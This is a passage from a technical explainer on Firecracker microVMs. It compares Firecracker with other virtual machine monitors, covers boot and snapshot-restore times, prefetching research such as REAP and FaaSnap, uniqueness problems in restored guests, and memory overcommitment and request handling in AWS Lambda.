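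The faster engine is harder to contain, however. The host kernel creates extra threads to do the work, and on the Linux version that the documentation describes, Firecracker's cgroup does not limit them. A guest could therefore use processor time and memory that the host cannot charge to it. The documentation gives the maximum number of these threads for each disk as:

1 + *N* × min(128, 4*C*)

Here *N* is the number of memory regions in the server, usually one per processor chip, and *C* is the number of processor cores visible to Linux. A server with two regions and 48 cores could have 257 threads for each disk. A thousand microVMs with one disk each could have 257,000 threads, which might use up the host's process numbers and prevent new processes from starting. Newer Linux kernels fix the cgroup problem and let programs lower the maximum, and Firecracker now supports some of those kernels.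 However, antiTree found in September 2026 that Firecracker still labeled the engine a developer preview.

Firecracker's use of one thread to emulate all of a guest's devices also meant that, until version 1.13, a slow enough disk could starve the guest's other devices.

### What Firecracker has added since 2020

Firecracker has gradually gained devices. Its FAQ at one point listed six, including two additions, *vsock*, which directly connects host and guest programs, and a *balloon*, which lets the host reclaim memory from the guest. Firecracker later added a source of random numbers. In December 2025, Firecracker 1.14 added a device that presents a file on the host as if it were memory, and another that gives a running guest more memory. With these, Firecracker has seven virtio devices, plus the serial console and keyboard controller.

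Firecracker also reversed one of its best-known omissions in 2025, when version 1.13 added optional PCI support. Version 1.16, released in June 2026, built on this with a preview feature that lets operators attach and remove disks and network cards while the guest is running. The out-of-bounds write that AWS reported in April 2026 was in the new PCI code. Operators who had left PCI off were not exposed to it, because their guests used the older method of reaching devices.

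A guest can send device requests only to devices that the VMM supports and the operator has attached, so a guest without a memory device cannot send malformed requests to one. But an optional feature can weaken the defenses of people who never use it, as io_uring does because the default filter still allows it. As of version 1.16, Firecracker does not support graphics, USB or shared folders.

### How other monitors choose their features

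Other projects kept some of the features that AWS removed, usually because they run different kinds of programs:

| Software | Devices | Guest kernel | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | Seven virtio devices, serial console, minimal keyboard controller | Linux, supplied by the operator | Serverless functions and containers from many tenants |
| Cloud Hypervisor | Virtio devices, shared folders, physical PCI devices | Linux or Windows | General cloud servers |
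| crosvm | Virtio devices, shared folders, graphics, USB, sound | Mainly Linux and Android | Applications on ChromeOS and Android devices |
| libkrun | Virtio devices, shared folders, graphics | Linux, bundled with the software | Developer tools and containers |
| QEMU's microvm machine type | A few virtio devices and optional old PC devices | Linux | Short-lived guests for existing QEMU users |
| Kata Containers | Depends on the VMM | Linux, with a program that manages containers | Standard containers inside virtual machines |
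| Hyperlight | No conventional devices | None | Single functions inside another application |

QEMU's developers modeled the microvm machine type on Firecracker. The microvm type gives the guest far fewer devices while keeping QEMU's tools and management interface.

Kata Containers relies on a separate VMM, which can be QEMU, Cloud Hypervisor or Firecracker. The choice affects, for example, how the guest gets a container's files. Kata normally shares them as a folder, but with Firecracker it has to supply them as a virtual disk. PipeOps, a small project that offers a Firecracker-only alternative, attributes part of Kata's overhead to the extra layers needed to support several VMMs.

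Microsoft's Hyperlight, released in 2024, leaves out even the guest kernel. An application uses it to create a virtual machine with some memory and a virtual CPU, then calls a function inside it. That function can call back only to functions the application provides. The interface is therefore very small, but ordinary Linux programs cannot run there. Programmers have to build their code for Hyperlight or use a language runtime adapted to it.

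The projects also differ in how they confine the VMM. Cloud Hypervisor's *Seccomp filtering* describes filters that are enabled by default, with separate ones for different kinds of thread. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found filters on 32 of the 33 threads in a Cloud Hypervisor process, but none on the 16 threads of a product based on libkrun, which leaves this protection to the operator. An attacker who escaped from the libkrun guest into its VMM would therefore control a much less restricted process.

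A VMM with more features does not always use more of the host kernel in normal operation. When Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran the same Python program in three products, Cloud Hypervisor made 8 different system calls, Firecracker 13 and libkrun 25. Each added device still gives a hostile guest another kind of request to try.

Supporting a graphics processor (GPU) can add a lot of software that the host must trust. crosvm and libkrun can provide a virtual GPU, which passes the guest's commands to graphics software on the host. That software is far larger than a 1,400-line virtual disk, and it was mostly written for trusted programs. Cloud Hypervisor can instead give a guest direct control of a physical GPU. The VMM then has less to interpret, but the trusted computing base grows to include the GPU's own software and the hardware that stops it from reading other tenants' memory. The host usually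 also has to keep all of the guest's memory in place, because the GPU may access any of it without warning. The host then can't lend the unused part to other guests, which is a serious drawback for a service like Lambda. Agache and colleagues rejected direct access to physical network cards and drives for a related reason. It would have been nearly as fast as bare metal, but the hardware could not support thousands of short-lived virtual machines.

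Shared folders let developers edit a file on their own computer and run it immediately in the guest. On a laptop with one user, that convenience may justify the extra host code needed to share folders. A service with thousands of tenants has more to lose from a flaw in that code. If its customers still need shared files, though, the operator may end up running a file server that guests reach over the network. That server also handles requests from hostile guests, so leaving shared folders out of the VMM improves security only if the server is simpler or better confined than the code it replaces.

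## Booting and restoring a microVM in milliseconds

Leaving out devices also makes a microVM start faster, because the VMM has fewer devices to create and the guest kernel has fewer to look for. The speed matters most when a request arrives and the service has no environment ready. The wait while it creates one is called a *cold start*.

Advertised start times are hard to compare because people stop timing at different points. During a boot, the VMM process starts and sets up the guest, then the guest kernel starts, and finally the application loads and becomes ready for requests. A service can also *restore* a microVM that it saved earlier with the application already loaded. A restored guest may resume running within a few milliseconds but still take 200 milliseconds to answer its first request.

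### The boot-time budget

The figure of under 125 milliseconds from Agache and colleagues covers the time until the guest starts running application code. It assumes a Linux kernel that AWS configured for microVMs. They also measured how much time several other choices add:

| Part of the boot | Time |
|---|---|
| Boot with AWS's recommended kernel and settings | Under 125 ms |
| Network interface with a fixed address | About 20 ms more |
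| Compressed kernel | About 40 ms more |
| Logging to the serial console | Up to 70 ms more |
| Standard Ubuntu 18.04 kernel | About 900 ms more |
| Total with all of these | Up to about 1,155 ms |

The total is only a rough guide, because some of these costs may overlap.

A compressed kernel has to unpack itself before it can run, so Firecracker loads an uncompressed one. Console logging is slow because the guest writes each character to the serial port separately, and each write causes a VM exit. If a boot log had 10,000 characters and each exit took 7 microseconds to handle, logging would take 70 milliseconds.

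The standard Ubuntu kernel looks for old PC devices that Firecracker doesn't have and waits for each search to time out. It also loads drivers the guest doesn't need from a 44-megabyte collection. AWS's kernel contains almost no drivers except those for virtio and the serial port. An operator who replaces QEMU with Firecracker but keeps a standard guest kernel will miss most of the possible improvement in boot time.

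### Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and QEMU compared

AWS compared the three VMMs on a server with 48 cores and 384 gigabytes of memory. Each guest had one virtual CPU, 256 megabytes of memory and no network. AWS measured the time from the start of the VMM process until the guest kernel launched its first program. That program only wrote to a chosen port, which forced a VM exit, and AWS had modified each VMM to quit when that happened. The results therefore exclude the time a real application needs to load.

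AWS also timed Firecracker with the process already running and configured, starting the clock at the final command to boot the guest. The measured time was shorter because Firecracker had already handled several API requests, such as those specifying the kernel and the disk. AWS was considering combining these requests into one. It was also considering allocating the guest's memory and loading its kernel during configuration, which would leave even less to do when a customer's request arrives.

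In the first experiment, AWS booted 500 guests one after another. Pre-configured Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor booted about twice as fast as QEMU, and their boot times varied less. When Firecracker was started from scratch, its boot times fell between those of QEMU and the two faster setups. Cloud Hypervisor was marginally faster than pre-configured Firecracker, even though Firecracker has a shorter device list.

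Part of QEMU's delay came from accepting only compressed kernels, which added about 40 milliseconds, and from needing a BIOS. AWS had already replaced the default BIOS with a minimal one, which saved about 20 milliseconds.

AWS then booted 1,000 guests, 50 at a time. With pre-configured Firecracker, 99% of guests booted within 146 milliseconds, compared with 158 for Cloud Hypervisor. Both were again significantly faster than QEMU and than Firecracker started from scratch. The 12-millisecond difference is only weak evidence that one is better than the other, because it depends on about ten slow boots for each VMM and AWS notes that such tests vary from run to run. With 100 guests at a time, or about two for each core, Firecracker's 99% boot time rose only to 153 milliseconds.

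AWS reports that a microVM with a production kernel and an ordinary set of system programs boots in "as little as 150ms". This is still too slow for Lambda when a customer is waiting, so Lambda keeps a small pool of microVMs already booted.

### Getting the application ready

Booting is often the shorter part of a cold start. Ustiugov, Petrov and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots*, booted Firecracker through containerd, a widely used program for managing containers. This took 700 to 1,300 milliseconds, partly because containerd attaches another virtual disk with the container's files. The program inside the guest that receives requests then took up to several seconds to start.

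In *Catalyzer*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2020) measured these stages in gVisor, Google's sandbox, which handles a program's system calls in an ordinary process instead of in the host kernel. For a large Java program, gVisor took 22 milliseconds to prepare the sandbox and 1,850 milliseconds to start Java and load the program, so eliminating the sandbox preparation would have cut the total by only about 1%. For a trivial Python program, preparing the sandbox took most of the time. Du and colleagues also tested Firecracker and Docker and found that neither avoids the time an application needs to initialize.

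Initialization tends to take up most of a cold start on Lambda, according to *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021), a paper from AWS. A faster VMM barely helps a customer whose program needs many seconds to initialize. Saving a snapshot of the guest after initialization helps much more, because later starts can skip both the boot and the initialization.

### How a restore works

A *snapshot* is a saved copy of a virtual machine's memory and device state. With Firecracker, the service creates and uses one as follows:

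1. The service boots a microVM, waits until the application is ready, and pauses the virtual CPUs.
2. Firecracker saves the processor registers and the state of the virtual devices in one file, and the whole of the guest's memory in another. The service also needs a matching copy of the virtual disk.
3. When a request arrives, the service starts a new Firecracker process, which reads the first file and recreates the devices.
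4. Firecracker *maps* the memory file, which makes the file's contents appear as part of the process's own memory. Linux does not read the contents yet. Firecracker gives this memory to KVM as the guest's memory.
5. The virtual CPUs continue from the instruction where they stopped.
6. When the guest first touches a page, KVM adds the missing second-level entry, as in any microVM, but the host kernel first has to read the page from the file.

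This last step is a *page fault*. The mapping is private, so when the guest changes a page, Linux gives it a separate copy and leaves the file intact. The service can therefore restore many guests from the same snapshot. It can also use snapshots to pause a long-running session, such as an AI agent's, and continue it later.

Firecracker can resume a guest quickly because it reads memory only on demand. Its snapshot documentation has given a target of under 8 milliseconds on Intel processors and under 3 on ARM, for a guest with two virtual CPUs and 512 megabytes of memory. Reading all 512 megabytes first, from a drive that delivers a gigabyte a second, would take about half a second. QEMU can now also load a snapshot on demand, as its *Fast Snapshot Load* describes.

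### Why the first request is slow

When a guest resumes quickly, the delay moves to its first request. Ustiugov and colleagues restored Firecracker guests running ten functions, from "hello world" to video processing. They kept the snapshots on a local solid-state drive and, before each run, emptied the host's *page cache*, where Linux keeps recently used file data in memory.

Restoring the VMM and its devices took 50 milliseconds for the "hello world" function. The function then took 182 milliseconds to respond, compared with 1 millisecond in a guest that was already running. It touched about 8 megabytes of memory, mostly for the guest's networking and the software that receives requests. That is roughly 2,000 4-kilobyte pages, so the delay averaged about 90 microseconds per page.

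The drive could deliver 850 megabytes a second, but the guest received only about 43. The virtual CPU stops at every page fault, so the drive usually had just one small request at a time. Linux also reads nearby pages at each fault, but this helped little because the pages these functions needed were scattered through memory, mostly in runs of only two or three.

A *major* page fault has to wait for the disk, while a *minor* one finds the data already in the host's memory and only has to add it to the page tables. Ao, Porter and Voelker (2022), in *FaaSnap*, measured both in an image-processing function:

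| State of the guest | Page faults | Average time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already running | About 4,000 | 2.5 µs | 12 ms |
| Restored, snapshot in the page cache | About 9,000 | 3.7 µs | 35 ms |
| Restored, snapshot on disk | About 9,000 | 13.3 µs | 120 ms |

Most of the extra time came from a small number of major faults. Nearly 9% of the faults in the last row took more than 32 microseconds, and most of the others were minor.

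### Loading pages before the guest needs them

Ustiugov and colleagues found that a function uses mostly the same pages each time it runs. This *working set* averaged 24 megabytes, or 9% of the memory in use after an ordinary boot. When the input changed, more than 97% of the pages stayed the same for seven of the ten functions, and more than 76% for the other three, which had large inputs such as photos or videos.

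Their system, REAP (short for Record-and-Prefetch), uses this regularity. It runs as part of vHive, their open platform for experiments with serverless computing. The first time a function runs from a snapshot, REAP records which pages the guest touches and copies them into one compact file. On later starts, it reads that file in a single operation and puts the pages into the guest's memory before the function runs. It still handles any other pages one at a time.

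The compact file matters because drives read one large block much faster than many scattered small ones. When the researchers fetched the recorded pages from the original snapshot with many requests at once, "hello world" still took 118 milliseconds to answer. With the compact file, fetching the pages took 29 milliseconds, and bypassing the host's page cache reduced this to 15.

REAP made cold requests 3.7 times as fast on average, with speedups ranging from 1.04 to 9.7 times. The recording run was 28% slower on average, but later runs quickly make up for the lost time if the function runs often enough. REAP also helped on slower storage, where the average speedup from a hard disk was 5.4 times. But when eight guests started at once, the time for "hello world" rose from 70 to 185 milliseconds, and with 16 or more the drive became the bottleneck.

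REAP's main weakness is in handling functions whose behavior changes with their input. The video-processing function received a video with a different aspect ratio from the one used during recording, and the researchers suspect that this changed where the function placed data in memory. REAP then had to fetch many pages individually.

Ao and colleagues found the same weakness when they varied the inputs of other functions. REAP was often slower than an ordinary Firecracker restore when the input was larger than the one used in the recording. REAP also makes the guest wait until the whole working set has loaded, which takes a long time when the set is large.

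FaaSnap starts the guest immediately and loads pages while it runs. It tries to load each page before the guest needs it, roughly following the order in which the guest used the pages during a first run. Following that order exactly would require scattered disk reads, so FaaSnap divides the pages into groups of 1,024 by order of use, sorts each group by memory address, and stores the result in a compact file. It also records the nearby pages that Linux read during the first run, since a different input may need them.

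FaaSnap also avoids unnecessary disk reads when the guest allocates memory. The guest kernel fills an unused page with zeros before giving it to a program. After an ordinary restore, this makes the host first read the page's old contents from disk, even though the guest is about to overwrite them. FaaSnap finds the pages in the snapshot that contain only zeros and supplies them from empty host memory instead. During recording, a modified guest kernel also clears the pages it frees, so that FaaSnap can treat them the same way.

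A function that fills 512 megabytes of new memory took 1,040 milliseconds with an ordinary Firecracker restore, 1,108 with REAP and 596 with FaaSnap. Across all tests, FaaSnap was on average 2.0 times as fast as an ordinary restore and 1.4 times as fast as REAP. It was only 3.5% slower than restoring a snapshot already in the host's memory. With snapshots on network storage, FaaSnap was 28% slower than with a local drive, but still about twice as fast as an ordinary restore from the same storage.

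Ustiugov and colleagues had to add almost 200 lines to Firecracker so that REAP could handle page faults. Firecracker now lets a separate host process supply missing pages, so an operator can add prefetching without changing Firecracker itself. That process controls the contents of the guest's memory, so it becomes part of the trusted computing base.

### Copying a sandbox that is already running

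Du and colleagues built Catalyzer to restore gVisor sandboxes. With gVisor's own restore feature, a large Java program took about 400 milliseconds to start. Rebuilding the almost 38,000 objects that gVisor's kernel used to track threads, timers and open files took about 136 milliseconds, and unpacking and loading the program's memory took another 129. A Firecracker snapshot avoids most of this rebuilding because the saved memory already contains the guest kernel's records.

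Catalyzer saves the records in nearly the same form they take in memory, so it can map them directly and then correct the addresses that link them. It reopens most files only when the program uses them. Starting from disk takes 40 milliseconds. If another sandbox is already running the same function, the new one can share its memory until either changes it, which cuts the start time to 12 milliseconds.

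The fastest method copies a *template*, a running sandbox that has initialized the function but has not yet received a customer request. When Linux copies a process, it normally copies only one of its threads. Catalyzer therefore makes the template save and stop its other threads before the copy, then restarts them in the new sandbox. This takes about 1 millisecond, but the template must stay in memory, so the method suits functions that customers use often.

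Ustiugov and colleagues point out that Du and colleagues stopped timing when the function began to run, before most of its page faults occurred, and that the 12-millisecond and 1-millisecond methods make sandboxes share memory, which production services generally forbid for security reasons.

### Comparing published restore times

The figures above cover quite different parts of a cold start:

| Result | Clock starts | Clock stops |
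|---|---|---|
| Firecracker boot, 146 ms at the 99th percentile | Final command to boot | Guest kernel starts its first program |
| Firecracker restore, target under 8 ms | Restore begins | Guest resumes |
| Catalyzer start from disk, 40 ms | Request arrives | Function begins to run |
| REAP, "hello world", 70 ms | Request reaches the server | Answer is ready |

REAP's figure is the most useful of these, though not the smallest, because it covers the time until the answer is ready, which is what a customer notices. *How Low Can You Go?* (2021) reports that a system called SnapFaaS was up to 18.8 times as fast as a version of REAP at getting a guest ready for requests, but at most 9.9 times as fast when running the function was included. With any method of restoring, the advantage shrinks further for functions that take a long time to run.

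More recent work focuses on the page faults that remain after prefetching. *Taming Serverless Cold Starts Through OS Co-Design* (2025) points out that even a minor fault forces a VM exit, which takes hundreds of processor cycles before the host can begin to handle the fault. A function with a lot of data may cause thousands of these faults. Ao and colleagues found that they took 35 milliseconds in total, even with the whole snapshot already in the host's memory. Prefetching into the page cache can't prevent these faults, because each page still needs an entry in the guest's second-level page tables.

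*Aquifer* (2026) stores snapshots in a memory pool that several servers can access. It leaves out zero-filled pages and separates the pages a guest is likely to need from the rest. It also reports that a restored microVM writes to almost every page it touches. The host therefore makes a private copy of most of those pages, so mapping them from a shared file first mainly adds page faults.

Because Aquifer leaves pages out, its stored snapshot isn't one continuous copy of the guest's memory. Earlier systems rely on a continuous copy when they map the snapshot from a file, so Aquifer has to put the pages into the guest another way. Aquifer's main advantage may be that a server can quickly restore a function whose snapshot isn't on that server's drive.

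AWS offers snapshot restore to customers through Lambda SnapStart, which saves a function's state after initialization and starts later copies from it. In an article on using SnapStart with Pulumi's cloud configuration software, Kodroff reports that functions start up to ten times as fast, particularly those written in Java. Functions that already initialize quickly have little to gain.

### Restored guests with the same secrets

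A snapshot copies everything in memory, including data that should exist only once. For example, programs usually generate random numbers from a secret internal state that entirely determines the next number. Suppose a website gives each visitor a random 128-bit token to identify their login. Two properly random tokens have a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of matching, but if the service restores two guests from one snapshot and nothing refreshes the state, both may give their first visitor the same token. One visitor could then gain access to the other's account.

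Every copy also contains the identifiers and open network connections that the application had created before the snapshot. The computer at the other end of each connection has a record of only one, so if two guests both try to use it, their messages will conflict. Firecracker does not guarantee that a guest's network will keep working after a restore. The copies also start with the same network address, so the operator has to keep their traffic separate on the host.

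The main remedy for repeated random numbers is the *virtual machine generation identifier*, or VMGenID, a random 128-bit number that the VMM places in the guest's memory. According to the UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID*, the VMM must change this number whenever it restores a snapshot or backup, or copies a virtual machine. The number stays the same when the guest reboots, moves to another server, or pauses and resumes, because none of these duplicates the guest or returns it to an earlier state.

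When Firecracker restores a guest, it writes a new identifier and notifies the guest kernel. Linux then mixes the identifier into its random number generator, so each copy starts producing different numbers. According to the Firecracker project, Linux has supported this since version 5.18 on most PC-type systems and since version 6.10 on systems that describe their hardware with a device tree. Older guest kernels ignore the new identifier, so their generators aren't refreshed unless the operator does it another way.

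With this method, the guest may briefly run other code before its kernel handles the notification, and that code could still use the old random state. AWS's *#snapsafety* (2024) calls the mechanism "slightly racy" for this reason. A service can avoid the problem by sending no requests to a restored guest until the guest has refreshed its random state.

Programs with their own random number generators are harder to fix, because refreshing the kernel's generator doesn't refresh theirs. Firecracker's *Entropy for Clones* warns that these programs may continue to produce the same numbers in every copy. In *#snapsafe*, a proposal for a conference session, AWS engineer Chalios (2022) notes that existing identifiers also stay the same.

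*Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* proposed two additions to Linux for such programs. One would let a program mark memory for the kernel to erase when the virtual machine is suspended. The other would provide a counter that changes after a restore, so that a program could check whether its random state was out of date. Linux later gained a simpler mechanism that notifies ordinary programs when the VMGenID changes. Each program still has to listen for the notification and determine what to replace.

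AWS leaves part of this work to customers of Lambda MicroVMs, a service that starts every microVM from a snapshot of the customer's application. AWS's *Working with snapshots* tells customers to create identifiers and secrets only after a microVM has started. If the application created any earlier, the customer can replace them in code that Lambda runs at each start. AWS also provides a version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, modified to work safely with snapshots. AWS's software for connecting to its services usually reconnects automatically, but customers have to check other connections themselves.

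These measures don't protect secrets that were in memory when the service saved the snapshot. If an application had loaded a database password by then, the password is in the snapshot file, and anyone who can read the file can extract it. The service therefore has to protect snapshots as carefully as passwords, or load passwords only after a restore.

Guests restored from the same snapshot also share a memory layout. Linux normally places a program's code and data at random addresses, so that an attacker who finds a flaw cannot easily predict where anything is. But an attacker who learns the layout of one restored guest knows the layout of the others. Ustiugov and colleagues suggest periodically making a new snapshot, or rearranging the guest's memory during a restore. Rearranging memory would require changes to the guest's page tables, while a new snapshot requires only another boot and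 initialization, which the service can do before any customer is waiting.

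## Memory, density and use in serverless platforms

A service that can start guests quickly needs to run them only while customers are using them. Its costs then depend largely on how many guests fit on each server, which is often limited by memory. This matters most for *serverless* platforms such as Lambda, where the provider manages the servers and customers pay only for what their code uses.

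### The memory each guest adds

Agache and colleagues measured the memory overhead of Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and QEMU. For each VMM process, they added up the memory regions it did not share with other processes and subtracted the memory configured for the guest. The overhead was about 3 megabytes for Firecracker, 13 for Cloud Hypervisor and 131 for QEMU, and it stayed nearly constant as they increased the guest's size.

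A fixed overhead matters most for small guests. The test server had 384 gigabytes of memory, or 393,216 megabytes. A 128-megabyte function on Firecracker takes up 131 megabytes, so about 3,000 would fit:

| VMM | Overhead per guest | 128-megabyte functions that fit | 1,024-megabyte functions that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 MB | 3,072 | 384 |
| Firecracker | 3 MB | About 3,000 | 382 |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 13 MB | About 2,790 | 379 |
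| QEMU | 131 MB | About 1,520 | 340 |

QEMU's overhead halves the number of small functions that fit in a server's memory, but reduces the number of larger ones by only about a tenth. AWS initially aimed for an overhead of at most 10%, or 12.8 megabytes for a 128-megabyte function. Cloud Hypervisor uses slightly more than that. Lambda functions can still be as small as 128 megabytes, and as large as 10,240, according to AWS's *Lambda quotas*.

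These counts are too high for a real server, which also needs memory for the host's software. The measurement also excluded the VMM's program code, since several processes can normally share one copy. But the jailer gives each Firecracker process a private copy, so a production server may hold thousands of copies. The host kernel also needs memory for the second-level page tables. These take about 256 kilobytes for a small guest, at 8 bytes for each of its 32,768 pages.

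The guest kernel usually needs much more memory than any of these. It runs inside the guest's configured memory, so the measured overhead doesn't include it. The provider can either let the kernel use part of the customer's 128 megabytes or give the guest more memory. If the kernel and its supporting programs needed 30 megabytes, for example, and the provider added that to each guest, only about 2,440 functions would fit with Firecracker. A trimmed guest kernel therefore increases density as well as shortening boot time.

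### Promising more than the server has

Lambda offers its customers more total memory and processor time than its servers have. This *overcommitment* works because most guests use much less than their limit most of the time.

An idle guest holds memory but uses hardly any processor time. Agache and colleagues put memory at roughly 40% of the capital cost of a typical server, so keeping a guest idle should cost about 40% as much as keeping it busy. This holds only if other guests can use the idle guest's share of the processor.

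Small functions make some overcommitment of processors hard to avoid. Lambda allocates processor time in proportion to memory, and a function with 1,769 megabytes gets the equivalent of one virtual CPU. A 128-megabyte function therefore gets about 7% of one, and 3,000 of them get about 217 virtual CPUs. The test server had 48 cores, so filling its memory once with these functions would allocate about four and a half times its processor capacity, if each virtual CPU represents one core.

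A host can also overcommit memory, because KVM allocates a physical page only when the guest first touches it. A guest with a 1,024 MB limit that has touched 200 MB uses about 200 MB of the host's memory. AWS tested overcommitment ratios of more than 20 for memory and processors, and used ratios as high as 10 in production without problems.

Agache and colleagues describe overcommitment as "a statistical bet". The provider sets a target, such as giving every function all the resources it needs 99.99% of the time. It has to buy enough servers for near-peak demand, but its revenue depends on average demand. Running many unrelated functions together brings near-peak demand closer to the average.

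Suppose each of *N* unrelated functions uses μ cores on average, with a standard deviation of σ. Their total use has a mean of *N*μ and a standard deviation of σ√*N*, because some functions are busy while others are quiet. Relative to the mean, the variation is:

σ√*N* / *N*μ = σ / (μ√*N*)

With 100 times as many functions, the relative variation is a tenth as large. For example, suppose each function is busy a tenth of the time and uses one core when busy. A group of 100 functions uses 10 cores on average, but needs 23 to have enough 99.99% of the time. A group of 1,000 uses 100 on average and needs about 137. The spare capacity falls from 130% of average use to 37%. Spare capacity as a share of average use falls roughly with √*N*. Agache and colleagues write this about the ratio of peak to average use, but that ratio can't fall below 1.

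The calculation fails if the functions are related. If all 1,000 belonged to one online shop, a sale could make them busy at once, and they would need 1,000 cores. Lambda therefore tries to put unrelated functions on the same server. AWS can do this easily because it has hundreds of thousands of customers, but a company that runs Firecracker for a few similar customers would need proportionally more spare capacity.

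### Taking memory back from a guest

Overcommitting memory gets harder as guests run. A program in the guest may use 300 megabytes briefly and then free it, but the host cannot detect this, so KVM treats every page the guest has touched as still in use.

A *balloon* device lets the host reclaim memory with the guest's cooperation. To reclaim 64 megabytes, the VMM requests 16,384 pages from the balloon driver in the guest kernel. The driver allocates them, so nothing else in the guest can use them, and sends their addresses to the VMM through a virtio queue. The VMM then notifies the host kernel that their contents can be discarded. The host removes the pages from the second-level tables and can give the memory to another guest. To return memory, the VMM instructs the driver to free some pages, and KVM supplies new, zero-filled ones when the guest next accesses them.

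A hostile guest can ignore the balloon's request for memory, or report pages as unused and then use them again. It would get empty pages rather than another tenant's data, but the host would lose the memory it expected to save. The operator therefore can't rely on a balloon to limit a guest's memory use. Even if the guest cooperates, taking too much memory may leave the customer's program without enough to continue. Lambda can also shut down idle microVMs, which is simpler.

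Another way to save memory is to store identical pages once. Hundreds of guests may run the same kernel and language runtime, so much of their memory is the same. A Linux feature called *samepage merging* finds these pages, keeps one copy, and gives a guest its own copy when it tries to change the page. AWS turns this off for Lambda because differences in timing can reveal to one tenant what another has in memory. AWS also turns off swapping to disk, so the host can't use its drives as extra memory when too many guests become busy. Agache and colleagues leave the problem of sharing memory without weakening isolation to future research.

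### One request through Lambda

In the design that Agache and colleagues describe, a request to run a Lambda function takes the following path:

1. The request arrives at a *frontend* server, which checks that the caller may run the function and loads the function's settings.
2. The frontend asks the *worker manager* for a *slot*, which is a microVM with the function already loaded. The worker manager keeps track of where each function's slots are. It takes less than 10 milliseconds for 99.9% of requests.
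3. If a slot is free, the worker manager reserves it and tells the frontend where to find it.
4. If none is free, the worker manager asks the *placement service* for a new one. This service chooses a *worker*, one of the servers that run microVMs, and tells it to create the slot. Choosing usually takes less than 20 milliseconds.
5. The frontend sends the request's data directly to the worker. There, the MicroManager passes it into the microVM over a network connection.
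6. A small program in the guest gives the data to the customer's code. The MicroManager receives the response and returns it to the frontend.

The worker manager sends requests for one function to as few workers as possible, so that those workers can reuse code and connections they already have. The placement service, by contrast, spreads each function's slots across workers so that a sudden burst of requests for one function doesn't overload a single worker. It leases each slot to the worker manager for a fixed time, so that it is clear which service controls the slot. During the lease, the worker manager can assign requests to the slot without contacting the placement service again.

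A slot only ever runs one function. It handles requests one at a time, and the program keeps running between them, so data in memory can carry over from one request to the next. If a function adds 1 to a counter in memory and returns the result, successive requests to the same slot get 1, 2, 3 and so on. A function can therefore open a database connection once and use it for thousands of requests, but a programming error can also expose one user's data to the next.

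The 12-hour limit on each microVM also helps AWS update its servers by replacing them. Once the placement service stops creating slots on a worker, the last slot must end within 12 hours. AWS replaces servers even for small fixes. It had learned from a decade of running its services that servers updated in place tend to end up with different software, partly because the tools that install packages can give different results on different machines.

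### How many microVMs to keep ready

Each worker keeps a few booted microVMs ready for new slots. *Little's law*, a result from the study of queues, gives the average number it needs:

*L* = λ*W*

Here λ is the number of microVMs the worker has to create each second, *W* is the time each takes to create, and *L* is the average number being created at once. If a worker needs 8 new microVMs a second and each takes 125 milliseconds to boot, then *L* = 8 × 0.125 = 1, so one spare is enough on average. At 150 a second, the highest rate AWS reports for one server, the worker would need about 19. With virtual machines that took 2 seconds to boot, it would need 16 spares at 8 a second, and each would take up memory that AWS could otherwise sell. Requests come in bursts, so a real pool has to be larger than these averages.

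The same law gives the number of slots a function needs. If a function receives 100 requests a second and takes 0.2 seconds for each, it needs 20 slots on average.

The spare microVMs have booted but have not yet loaded the customer's program. Customers who can't accept the delay of loading it can pay for *provisioned concurrency*. According to AWS, this keeps a chosen number of slots fully initialized, so they respond within tens of milliseconds.

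### Moving Lambda to Firecracker

Lambda originally ran functions in containers, inside virtual machines that each served a single customer. A customer with one small function therefore needed a whole virtual machine, and AWS couldn't use its spare capacity for anyone else. In 2018, AWS began moving customers to Firecracker on bare-metal servers.

The 12-hour limit made the change gradual, because whenever an old slot expired, AWS could create its replacement on either system. Both systems used the same internal interface, so other parts of Lambda didn't have to change. AWS moved its own teams' functions first because it could inspect their code and measurements. It compared the two systems' delays and error rates, and could return a customer to the old system as soon as a problem appeared.

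Agache and colleagues report that the move was mostly uneventful. AWS turned off *hyperthreading*, which lets a processor core run two threads at once, on the Firecracker servers to reduce information leaks between tenants. This changed the timing of some programs and exposed minor bugs in AWS's software library and in Apache HttpClient, a common library for making web requests. Some customers also reported slow lookups of internet addresses. AWS moved them back to the old system, then found that a configuration error had stopped the microVMs from storing the results of earlier lookups.

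### Loading a 10-gigabyte program on demand

At first, Lambda limited each function's code and libraries to 250 megabytes. A worker downloaded the whole package and unpacked it before the function could start. In 2020, AWS began accepting container images of up to 10 gigabytes. A container image packages a program with all the files it needs. Lambda could start 15,000 containers a second for one customer, so downloading a full image of the largest size for each container would have required transferring about 160 terabytes a second.

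*On-demand Container Loading in AWS Lambda* (Brooker, Danilov and colleagues, 2023) describes how AWS avoided most of this work. It cites earlier research which found that, on average, containers need only 6.4% of their data to start. Many images also share files, and large bursts of new containers usually come from a few images.

When a customer uploads an image, Lambda combines its layers of files into a single virtual disk and divides that disk into 512-kilobyte chunks. A 10-gigabyte image has 20,480 chunks. If its program needed 6.4% of them, the worker would have to fetch only about 1,300 before the program was ready. Lambda always lays out the same files in the same way, so two images with the same base usually produce identical chunks, which Lambda stores only once.

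The microVM can start before the worker has any of these chunks. When the program reads from its disk, Firecracker passes the request to a *local agent*, a process on the host that serves only that function. The agent looks for the chunk in three places in turn:

| Location | Share of chunks found there | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Cache on the worker | 67% | Under 0.1 ms |
| Cache shared by nearby workers | 32% | About 2.75 ms |
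| S3, AWS's main storage service | 0.06% | More than 36 ms |

The shares are medians over a week in one large region. If the guest writes to the disk, the agent saves the change to encrypted storage on the worker and leaves the shared chunk unchanged.

AWS loads chunks, whereas several earlier systems loaded individual files. Brooker and colleagues rejected loading individual files because it would have exposed host file system code to the guest. Firecracker uses virtual disks instead of shared folders for the same reason.

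#### Sharing chunks without sharing keys

AWS also wanted each worker to be able to read only the images of functions assigned to it. Encryption normally prevents this kind of sharing, because the same file encrypted with two customers' keys produces different data. Lambda uses *convergent encryption*, which derives each chunk's key from the chunk's contents. Identical chunks therefore have the same key and remain identical after encryption, so Lambda can recognize duplicates without decrypting them.

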